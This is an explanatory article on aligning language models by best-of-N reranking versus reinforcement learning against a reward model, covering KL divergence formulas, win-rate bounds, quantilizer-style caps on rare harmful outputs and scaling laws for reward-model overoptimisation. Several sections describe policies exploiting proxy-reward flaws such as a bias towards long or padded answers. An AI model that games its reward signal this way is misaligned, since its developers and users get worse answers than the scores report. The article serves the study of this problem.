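# Best-of-N and rejection sampling compared with reinforcement learning for aligning language models, at equal compute and equal KL divergence

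## Reranking and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust the language model's weights so that responses the reward model scores highly become more probable.

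A simpler way to use a reward model is to leave the language model's weights alone, draw several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, or reranking. It raises the same score that RL does, so it is a natural baseline for RL. If reranking the original model's responses works just as well, the improvement comes mostly from the reward model. The two methods differ in when they use computation. RL needs most of its extra computation once, during training, while best-of-N needs extra computation on every prompt.

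### From human comparisons to a score

In RL, a language model is called a policy because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The base policy, $\pi_0$, is the model before anyone optimises it against a reward. It has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example responses. Many papers call $\pi_0$ the reference policy.

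Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out a recipe that much later work followed. They paid people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and gathered about 65,000 comparisons. For the reward model they took a supervised summarisation model and added an output layer that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

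$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another is 50% if the two score equally and about 73% if the first scores one point higher. If $y_w$ is the response that the human chose and $y_l$ is the other one, the loss for that pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that such data can determine only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

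The resulting reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained was biased towards longer summaries. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher about two-thirds of the time, whereas human judges preferred it about 76% of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the score that a method optimises, from the gold reward, the true quality that the score stands in for. True quality is expensive to measure, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

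### Training against the score

The obvious objective is to maximise expected reward and nothing else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this goes wrong even with a perfect reward model: the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, so the model loses its variety. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

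$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more probable each response from the new policy has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart, and at 1 nat a typical response from the new policy is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as it was before. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

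Most early RLHF systems optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and raises the probability of those that score higher than a learned estimate. PPO also limits the size of each update, so that one batch of samples cannot move the policy far.

The objective has an exact solution, which needs no RL to write down:

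$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

This is the tilted policy, which reweights the base policy towards high reward. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi_\beta$ into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

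Nobody can sum over all possible texts to compute $Z(x)$, so PPO only approximates the tilted policy. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate the problem of choosing a target distribution from the problem of producing samples from it. RL is one way to solve the second problem, and sampling methods are another. An RLHF model may disappoint because a flawed reward model gave it a bad target, or because the optimiser failed to reach a good one.

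### Choosing by the score

Best-of-N has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ responses to the prompt independently from the base policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Sampling several responses and reranking them with a reward model changes no weights, but it still gives every response some probability of being the final output, so it defines a policy. Researchers can measure that policy's KL divergence from the base model, as they would for a model trained with RL. They can also measure its win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its response to another policy's.

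Suppose the base policy can give only four responses, A to D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Best-of-2 returns A only when both draws are A, which has probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Both draws are A or B with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so best-of-2 returns B with probability $0.49 - 0.16 = 0.33$. The same subtraction gives 0.32 for C and 0.19 for D. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule that the probability of returning a given response is the probability that one draw scores no higher than it, raised to the power $n$, minus the probability that one draw scores strictly lower, also raised to the power $n$.

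With $\beta = 2$, the tilted policy multiplies the base probabilities by the weights $e^{r/2}$, which are 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 4.48. Dividing the products by their sum, $Z = 1.886$, gives the last column.

| | Reward | Base policy | Best-of-2 | Tilted policy, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.212 |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0.262 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.288 |
| D | 3 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.238 |
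| Expected reward | | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Win rate against base (ties count half) | | 50% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The tilted policy gets slightly more expected reward than best-of-2 at a slightly lower KL divergence. No policy can get more expected reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence. Best-of-2 still has the higher win rate, because win rate counts a win by three points the same as a win by one, and best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The tilted policy also depends on the size of the scores, and it returns both the best and the worst response more often than best-of-2 does. Doubling every reward would therefore leave best-of-2 unchanged but would have the same effect on the tilted policy as halving $\beta$.

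The example is generous to RL in one respect: it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

### Three procedures called "rejection sampling"

Papers on this subject often call best-of-N "rejection sampling", but in statistics that name refers to a different algorithm. The statistical algorithm draws a response from the base policy and accepts it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the response, it draws again. The accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. In the toy case with $\beta = 2$, it always accepts D and accepts A 22% of the time. It accepts 42% of all draws, so each accepted response takes about 2.4 draws on average, which is close to the compute used by best-of-2.

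The number of draws needed per accepted response rises steeply as $\beta$ shrinks. In an example from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), with $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of one point between a typical response and the best one, the algorithm accepts about one draw in 22,000. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) produced training data with a version of the classical method that drew a fixed batch of 64 candidates and kept 8. They also connected the two meanings of rejection sampling by showing that, as $\beta$ goes to zero, the procedure keeps only the top-scoring candidates in the batch and becomes best-of-N or its variant that keeps the best few.

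In the third usage, "rejection sampling" is a training method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the term for sampling 10 to 30 or more responses to each of many prompts, keeping the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuning the model on them with the ordinary supervised loss. This changes the model's weights, and afterwards the model needs only one sample per query. "Rejection-sampling fine-tuning" (RFT) is the clearer name for this procedure, and "best-of-N" is the clearer name for plain reranking.

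### What a gain over the base policy can establish

In the best-known result from Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of an RL-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Besides size, the models differ in two ways. The smaller one relied on a reward model trained on thousands of hours of human labelling, and it also went through RL. Comparing one sample from each model can't show which of these differences produced the gap.

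Any paper whose main evidence is an RL-trained model beating its own base policy has an attribution problem, because the gain could come from the reward model or from the training. Best-of-N separates the two by using the same reward model without any training. Anyone with the reward model and enough compute to draw the samples can get the best-of-N gain, so only the improvement beyond it can count as a contribution of RL.

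Stiennon and colleagues made this comparison in an appendix. Human labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward to be of similar quality. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from the reward model and that the method used to optimize against it matters little, but the appendix reports the result in a single sentence, with the data marked "not shown".

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions by browsing the web. They first trained it to imitate human demonstrations, then optimised against a reward model using RL and best-of-N, separately and together. People preferred the RL-trained model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. They preferred best-of-64 answers from the imitation model, with no further training, to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. Reranking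 the RL-trained model's answers did little better than reranking the imitation model's.

Part of the apparent gain from RL also came from comparing it with an insufficiently tuned baseline. Nakano and colleagues found that carefully tuning the imitation model's training length and sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) closed much of the gap they had originally seen between it and RL.

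Best-of-N is also an imperfect control. Sampling 64 attempts at a browsing task gives the model more chances to find a good page, so the benefit comes from extra computation as well as from the reward model. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-N policies. Nakano and colleagues suspected that this made it harder for best-of-N to exploit than for RL, which would favour best-of-N even though both methods used the same reward model.

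### Equal in what?

The two main ways to compare the methods fairly are at equal KL divergence from the base policy and at equal compute. Comparing at equal KL divergence shows which method gains more quality for the same distance from the base policy, which matters because a policy that stays close tends to keep the base policy's other abilities. Comparing at equal compute shows which method gains more quality from the same number of operations, counting both training and inference.

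Early evidence favours best-of-N when the methods are compared by KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues found that their PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the supervised model than best-of-N did at the same average reward. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern but concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, because training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes increase the KL divergence without affecting quality.

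Which method does better can depend on the compute budget. If the budget allows only one sample per question, best-of-N is the same as the base policy, and RL wins with the 58% preference rate that Nakano and colleagues measured. With 64 samples, best-of-N comes out ahead. The number of queries matters too. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger model with RL. That compute is spent once, so the amount per query shrinks as use grows, whereas best-of-N multiplies the sampling compute for every query by $N$.

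*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which the task is to write code that draws a picture. It estimates that an early training checkpoint would need about a million samples to match what RL added within a thousand training steps. Best-of-N with a million samples has a KL divergence of at most 12.8 nats from the policy it samples, which is not large, but drawing that many samples for every query is completely impractical.

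The estimate of a million samples is probably too high, though. It comes from extending fitted lines to the point where the two checkpoints would tie if each drew the same number of samples. The early checkpoint would need fewer samples to match a single response from the later one.

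## How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

Researchers have to estimate an RL-trained policy's KL divergence from the base policy by sampling from the trained policy. For best-of-N, they can calculate it with a formula that contains only $N$. As long as draws almost never repeat or tie, the prompt, the language model and the reward model don't affect the result.

### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, the quantile $u$ of a response is the probability that one draw from the base policy gets no higher a reward. A response at $u = 0.9$ scores at least as well as 90% of what the base policy writes. If no two responses have the same score and each response is very improbable, a draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere between $u = 0$ and $u = 1$, so the density of $u$ is 1 throughout.

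Best-of-N returns a response at or below quantile $u$ only when all $N$ draws land there, which happens with probability $u^N$. The derivative, $N u^{N-1}$, is the density of $u$ under best-of-N. Dividing it by the base policy's density of 1 gives the factor by which best-of-N changes the probability of each response:

$$\frac{\pi_N(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = N u^{N-1}$$

With $N = 4$, the best response becomes four times as probable, a response at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times as probable, and the median response half as probable.

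The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-N returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_0) = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N + (N-1) \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du$$

Integration by parts turns the last integral into $\big[u^N \log u\big]_0^1 - \int_0^1 u^{N-1} du$. The bracket is zero at both ends and the remaining integral is $1/N$, so

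$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

If every returned response sat at the top of the ranking, the divergence would be $\log N$. The best of $N$ draws usually falls a little short of the top, which reduces the divergence by $(N-1)/N$, or close to one nat for large $N$.

A response at quantile $u$ beats a fresh draw from the base policy with probability $u$, so the win rate is the average of $u$ under the same density, which is $\int_0^1 N u^N du = N/(N+1)$.

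| N | KL from base (nats) | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

These win rates come from the same reward model that picked the responses. Human judges preferred best-of-N responses much less often, choosing best-of-64 answers 68% of the time in the WebGPT experiments.

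### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula gives only an upper bound for a real language model, whose possible outputs are discrete. Many papers have treated the formula as exact.

To see why, suppose the base policy gives a response probability 0.3. That response occupies an interval of quantiles 0.3 wide, and best-of-N favours the upper end of the interval. The formula includes this shift in the divergence, although both ends produce the same text. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bases a proof on this idea and the data-processing inequality. The inequality implies that merging outcomes never increases KL divergence. The proof also covers responses with tied scores, provided that ties do not change which of the tied responses is more likely to be produced.

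In the earlier toy example with four responses, best-of-2 had a divergence of 0.157 nats, while the formula gives 0.193. The error can be far larger. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability $2^{-N}$, so as $N$ grows, the probability of the better one at most doubles, from 1/2 to nearly 1. The true divergence so never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

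The formula's accuracy depends on whether the same response is likely to appear more than once among the $N$ draws. If no response has a base probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For $N = 64$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is less than 0.01 nats. But if the top-scoring response has base probability $\varepsilon$ and $N\varepsilon$ is much larger than 1, the overestimate is roughly $\log(N\varepsilon)$ or more.

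By this test, the formula is usually safe for long, open-ended answers but not for short factual ones. Beirami and colleagues tried it on a few hand-picked prompts with Gemma 9B, an open model from Google. For prompts that leave little room for variety, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. One version of the experiment used the response's own probability as the reward, which favors common responses, but a reward for brevity produced similar results.

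Their proposed replacement uses $\varepsilon_N$, the base policy's probability for the response that best-of-N actually returned:

$$\hat{D} = (1-\varepsilon_N)^N \left[\log N + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon_N) - \frac{N-1}{N}\right] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon_N)^N\big) \log \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon_N)^N}{\varepsilon_N}$$

The weight $(1-\varepsilon_N)^N$ is the chance that a response with probability $\varepsilon_N$ does not appear in $N$ draws. When $\varepsilon_N$ is tiny, the weight is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. When $N\varepsilon_N$ is large, the second term dominates and the estimate approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon_N)$, the divergence of a policy that always returns that one response. In the two-response example with $N = 10$, the estimate is 0.687 nats, the true value is 0.685, and the usual formula gives 1.40.

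The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. This is unproven, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials produced no counterexample. The estimate can be noisy when a rare, high-scoring response appears in some sets of draws but not others, so it needs to be averaged over several runs.

For comparisons with RL, the direction of the formula's error matters more than its size. The formula can overestimate best-of-N's KL divergence from the base policy but never underestimate it, so best-of-N's true trade-off between reward and KL is at least as good as a plot based on the formula shows.

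The win rate $N/(N+1)$ is also an upper bound. To see why, suppose we draw $N+1$ responses from the base policy and pick one at random to be the opponent. The best-of-N response wins if the best of all $N+1$ is among the other $N$, which has probability $N/(N+1)$. If the same top response appears several times, the two sides may tie, which can lower the win rate but never raise it. In the two-response example, the win rate levels off at 75%.

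### Best-of-N beside the tilted policy

The tilted policy gives the highest expected reward available at its KL divergence, so best-of-N can at most match it at the same divergence. Both policies multiply the base policy's probabilities by a factor that rises with reward. For the tilted policy the factor is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and for best-of-N it is $N u^{N-1}$.

Since $u^{N-1} = e^{(N-1)\log u}$, best-of-N is itself a tilted policy, with reward $\log u$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. It is therefore the exact solution of a KL-penalised RL problem, though usually not the one the developer specified. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that if no two scores tie, best-of-N matches the solution to the developer's problem only when the scores have an upper limit and their distances below it follow an exponential distribution.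 There is no particular reason to expect a reward model's scores to meet these conditions, so it is more useful to ask how close the two policies are when they don't.

For win rate they come very close. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, look for the policy with the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average of $u$, so this is the familiar KL-penalised problem with $u$ in place of the reward, and its solution multiplies the base policy by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$. A larger $c$ means a stronger push towards high scores. Under the same assumption of many improbable responses, the win rate $W$ and the divergence $D$ of this optimal policy are

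$$W = \frac{1}{1 - e^{-c}} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D = cW - \log \frac{e^c - 1}{c}$$

At $N = 2$, best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons at 0.193 nats. The optimal policy reaches the same divergence at $c \approx 2.29$ and wins 67.6%. This gap of 0.9 percentage points is the largest for any $N$. At $N = 4$ the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at $N = 16$ they differ by about 0.01 percentage points. The gap shrinks because, for large $c$, the optimal policy's win rate and divergence simplify to $W \approx 1 - 1/c$ and $D \approx \log c - 1$. Setting $D$ equal to best-of-N's divergence gives $c \approx N + 1$, so the optimal policy's win rate is approximately $N/(N+1)$, the same as best-of-N's.

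If the reward model is also the judge and Gui and colleagues' assumptions hold, no training algorithm can beat best-of-N by as much as one percentage point of win rate at the same KL divergence. If an experiment shows a larger advantage for RL, either the judge disagrees with the reward model or the KL estimates are inaccurate.

Win rate does not measure margins, though. RL usually maximises expected reward, and the possible gain at a given KL divergence depends on how the rewards are distributed. Suppose the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting this distribution raises its mean without changing its shape. The KL divergence is exactly $D$ nats when the mean rises by $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, so the tilted policy gains $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. Mroueh proves that no policy can exceed this gain at the same KL divergence when the base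 policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

At $N = 64$ the divergence is 3.17 nats, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{2 \times 3.17} \approx 2.52$ standard deviations. The best of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, which is 93% of the ceiling. The tilted policy would need only about 2.75 nats to match that gain. Raising $N$ to 1,000, almost sixteen times as many samples, adds 0.9 of a standard deviation, for a gain of 3.24 against a ceiling of 3.44.

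Mroueh also concludes that a better optimiser cannot raise the ceiling and that only a base policy with heavier-tailed rewards can. With heavy-tailed rewards, however, best-of-N may fall well behind, because it ignores how much higher the top response's reward is than the next one's.

### The equivalence for long responses

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove a broader equivalence, which papers often cite as the reason best-of-N does so well. It rests on two simplifying assumptions. The language model is memoryless, so it draws every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward of a response is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens. Let the response have $m$ tokens, allow a divergence of $\delta$ nats per token, and set $N = e^{m\delta}$. Then, as $m$ grows,

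$$\frac{1}{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \to 0$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the tilted policy with a total divergence of $m\delta$ from the base policy.

Under these assumptions, a response's reward depends only on its mix of tokens. A mix $\delta$ nats from the base policy's usual one appears in roughly one in $e^{m\delta}$ responses. A sample of $N = e^{m\delta}$ responses should therefore contain mixes up to that distance but none farther away, and best-of-N returns the one with the highest reward. The tilted policy concentrates on the same mix because it also maximises reward within that distance.

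Yang and colleagues use a lemma to get from similar rewards to similar distributions, and it holds without either assumption. If a policy's KL divergence from the base policy is no larger than the tilted policy's, and its expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, then its divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. In the normal example at $N = 64$, this means best-of-N's divergence from the tilted policy is at most 0.44 nats.

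The theorem is weaker than "equivalence" suggests. The divergence per token goes to zero, but the total over the whole response may still grow. The number of samples required also grows exponentially with the response's length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response requires about 22,000 samples, and a 200-token response requires about 485 million.

Real language models are not memoryless either. Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove that assumption by proving the same limit when each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Their proof still requires the reward to be a sum of local terms. This is harder to justify, because a learned reward model scores the response as a whole, and one wrong step can ruin a long argument that is otherwise fine.

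Some evidence suggests that best-of-N closely matches the tilted policy well before the limit. Yang and colleagues generated random base policies and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and the divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. A reward model's scores may look quite different from these random distributions, though. Mroueh gives a bound for finite $N$, but it contains a factor $e^{2M/\beta}$ for rewards between $-M$ and $M$. This factor grows with $N$, because a larger $N$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$, so the bound is usually too large to be useful.

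Soft best-of-N approximates the tilted policy by changing the selection step. It draws $N$ responses as usual but then picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) shows that, for bounded rewards, the output distribution converges to the tilted policy with the same $\beta$ as $N$ grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Plain best-of-N at a fixed $N$ has no such general guarantee.

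*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary selection rule but randomises the number of samples, setting $N$ to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Averaging $N u^{N-1}$ over this random $N$ gives a factor close to exponential in $u$, which is the shape of the optimal policy. For evenly spread rewards, the method needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted policy to reach the same expected reward. A developer can therefore get very close to the target of RL without training anything, at least when the target is near enough to reach by sampling.

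### Matching a distant policy

For large $N$, the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ from the base policy is about $\log N - 1$, so matching the divergence of a policy $K$ nats away takes about $e^{K+1}$ samples per prompt. That is about 55 samples at 3 nats, 400 at 5 nats, 60,000 at 10 nats, and 1.3 billion at 20 nats.

RL has no such limit. Successive weight updates can move the policy 20 nats or more from the base policy, and each response still takes only one sample. It is therefore feasible to compare the two methods at equal KL only over the first several nats. An experiment that compares best-of-64 with an RL policy at 20 nats does not compare them at equal KL.

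A policy with a KL divergence of 20 nats from the base policy does not necessarily gain what best-of-N would gain with a billion samples, because two policies at the same distance can behave very differently. Gui and colleagues compared models trained with several preference-based methods and found large differences in response length that the estimated KL hardly reflected. In some cases the average length nearly doubled.

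### A cap on rare outputs

Best-of-N also guarantees that no response becomes more than $N$ times as probable as it was under the base policy. A limit on average KL divergence does not provide this safety property. The guarantee holds because best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the $N$ draws, and the chance of this is at most $N$ times the response's base probability. The same bound applies to any set of responses, such as all those that contain working instructions for a weapon, and it holds however inaccurate the reward model is.

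Suppose that one base response in a million is catastrophic and that the reward model gives these responses its highest scores. Best-of-64 then returns a catastrophic response at most 64 times in a million, and its divergence from the base policy is at most 3.17 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 3.17 nats could return catastrophic responses 27% of the time, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the change in probability, which is modest even when the change is huge. The tilted policy would do this if the reward model scored the catastrophic responses far above the rest and scored all the rest alike. In practice, RL also averages the KL penalty over prompts, so nearly all of the divergence may fall on a few prompts.

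Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule around this kind of cap in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as before. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), explains that a pure maximiser goes wrong when its utility function leaves something out, as when a system tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer keeps such disasters fairly rare if they are rare in the base distribution.

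A quantilizer with $q = 1/N$ and best-of-N both multiply a response's base probability by at most $N$. The quantilizer applies the full factor of $N$ to every response in the top $1/N$ and zero to all others, whereas the factor for best-of-N rises smoothly from zero to $N$ as the score increases. Drawing responses from a language model until one scores above a fixed threshold turns the model into a quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure rewind-and-repeat. If a single draw passes with probability $w$, the procedure takes $1/w$ draws on average, its KL divergence from the base policy is $\log(1/w)$, and its win rate against the base policy is $1 - w/2$.

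| | Average draws | KL from base (nats) | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| Threshold at the top 1/64 | 64 | 4.16 | 99.2% |
| Threshold with the same KL as best-of-64 | 24 | 3.17 | 97.9% |

At equal compute the threshold wins more often, and at equal KL best-of-N does.

The cap places no useful limit on faults that the base policy shows more often than once in $N$ responses. If 2% of base responses are padded with irrelevant detail and the reward model likes padding, best-of-64 may return padded responses most of the time without coming near the cap. At $N = 60{,}000$, even a response with a base probability of one in 100,000 could become the usual output.

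## What was measured when both methods optimised the same proxy

The formulas so far show how far each method can raise the reward model's score, but not how much true quality improves with it, because that depends on where the reward model is wrong. In the founding experiment on this question, Gao and colleagues optimised the same reward models with RL and with best-of-N and tracked true quality throughout.

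### A reward model in place of human judges

In place of human judges, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its early assistant InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

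The policy in the main experiments was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues trained it against each proxy using PPO with no KL penalty. For best-of-N they went up to 60,000 samples per prompt, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. A single pool of $M$ responses was enough to calculate the average result for every $N$ up to $M$. If the pool is sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the response at rank $i$ has the highest score in a random subset of $N$ with probability $\binom{i-1}{N-1}/\binom{M}{N}$.

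They set the base policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so gold gains are in standard deviations.

### Two fitted laws

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, these formulas fitted the gold reward $R$:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods, and $\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The square root is a natural scale because reward gains have a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also derives this ceiling for gold reward.

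Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance before overoptimisation sets in. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Some of the optimisation then goes into selecting lucky noise, and the gold reward rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the proxy gain is real. Gao and colleagues interpret the amount by which $\alpha$ falls below the proxy's slope as the size of this effect.

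Noise of this kind can slow the rise in gold reward but cannot reverse it, so something else must explain $\beta$. As optimisation proceeds, the responses become less like those the proxy was accurate on, and a pattern such as "longer answers are better" stops holding. Gao and colleagues think this accounts for most of $\beta$. Consistent with this, larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods. For RL, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size.

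Setting the derivative of each law to zero gives its peak. For best-of-N, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One figure caption in the paper lists $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which that maximum occurs.) For RL, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$, so the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta d^*$.

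The constants cancel if we divide distance by the distance at which the gain peaks, $s = d/d^*$. The gain as a fraction of its peak is then $2s - s^2$ for best-of-N and $s(1 - \log s)$ for RL.

| Distance relative to peak | KL relative to peak | Best-of-N: share of peak gain | RL: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

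If the fits are right, overshooting the peak by a given factor does much less damage under RL.

The best-of-N law is better supported than the RL law. Gao and colleagues proposed it when they had data only up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. They chose the RL law after trying several alternatives, and it can't be right near the base policy, where its slope is infinite. One alternative was $d(\alpha - \beta d^\gamma)$, which includes the best-of-N law as the case $\gamma = 1$. The best fits to the RL data had a small $\gamma$, which makes $d^\gamma$ behave much like a logarithm, so the best-of-N and RL curves seem to have different shapes in this experiment.

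The two laws are less clearly distinguishable in other data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the RL law to methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The law fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ had a similar error.

### RL travels farther for the same gain

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Doubling the number of samples in best-of-N never adds more than 0.69 nats. In RL without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This would be expected if successive updates push in a similar direction, since KL grows with the square of the displacement for small changes.

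The methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. RL started with a larger gap between the two rewards, so it needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-N's gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward. RL therefore does better in this experiment if each method stops at its peak, although a developer without a gold model would have to find that point through human evaluation.

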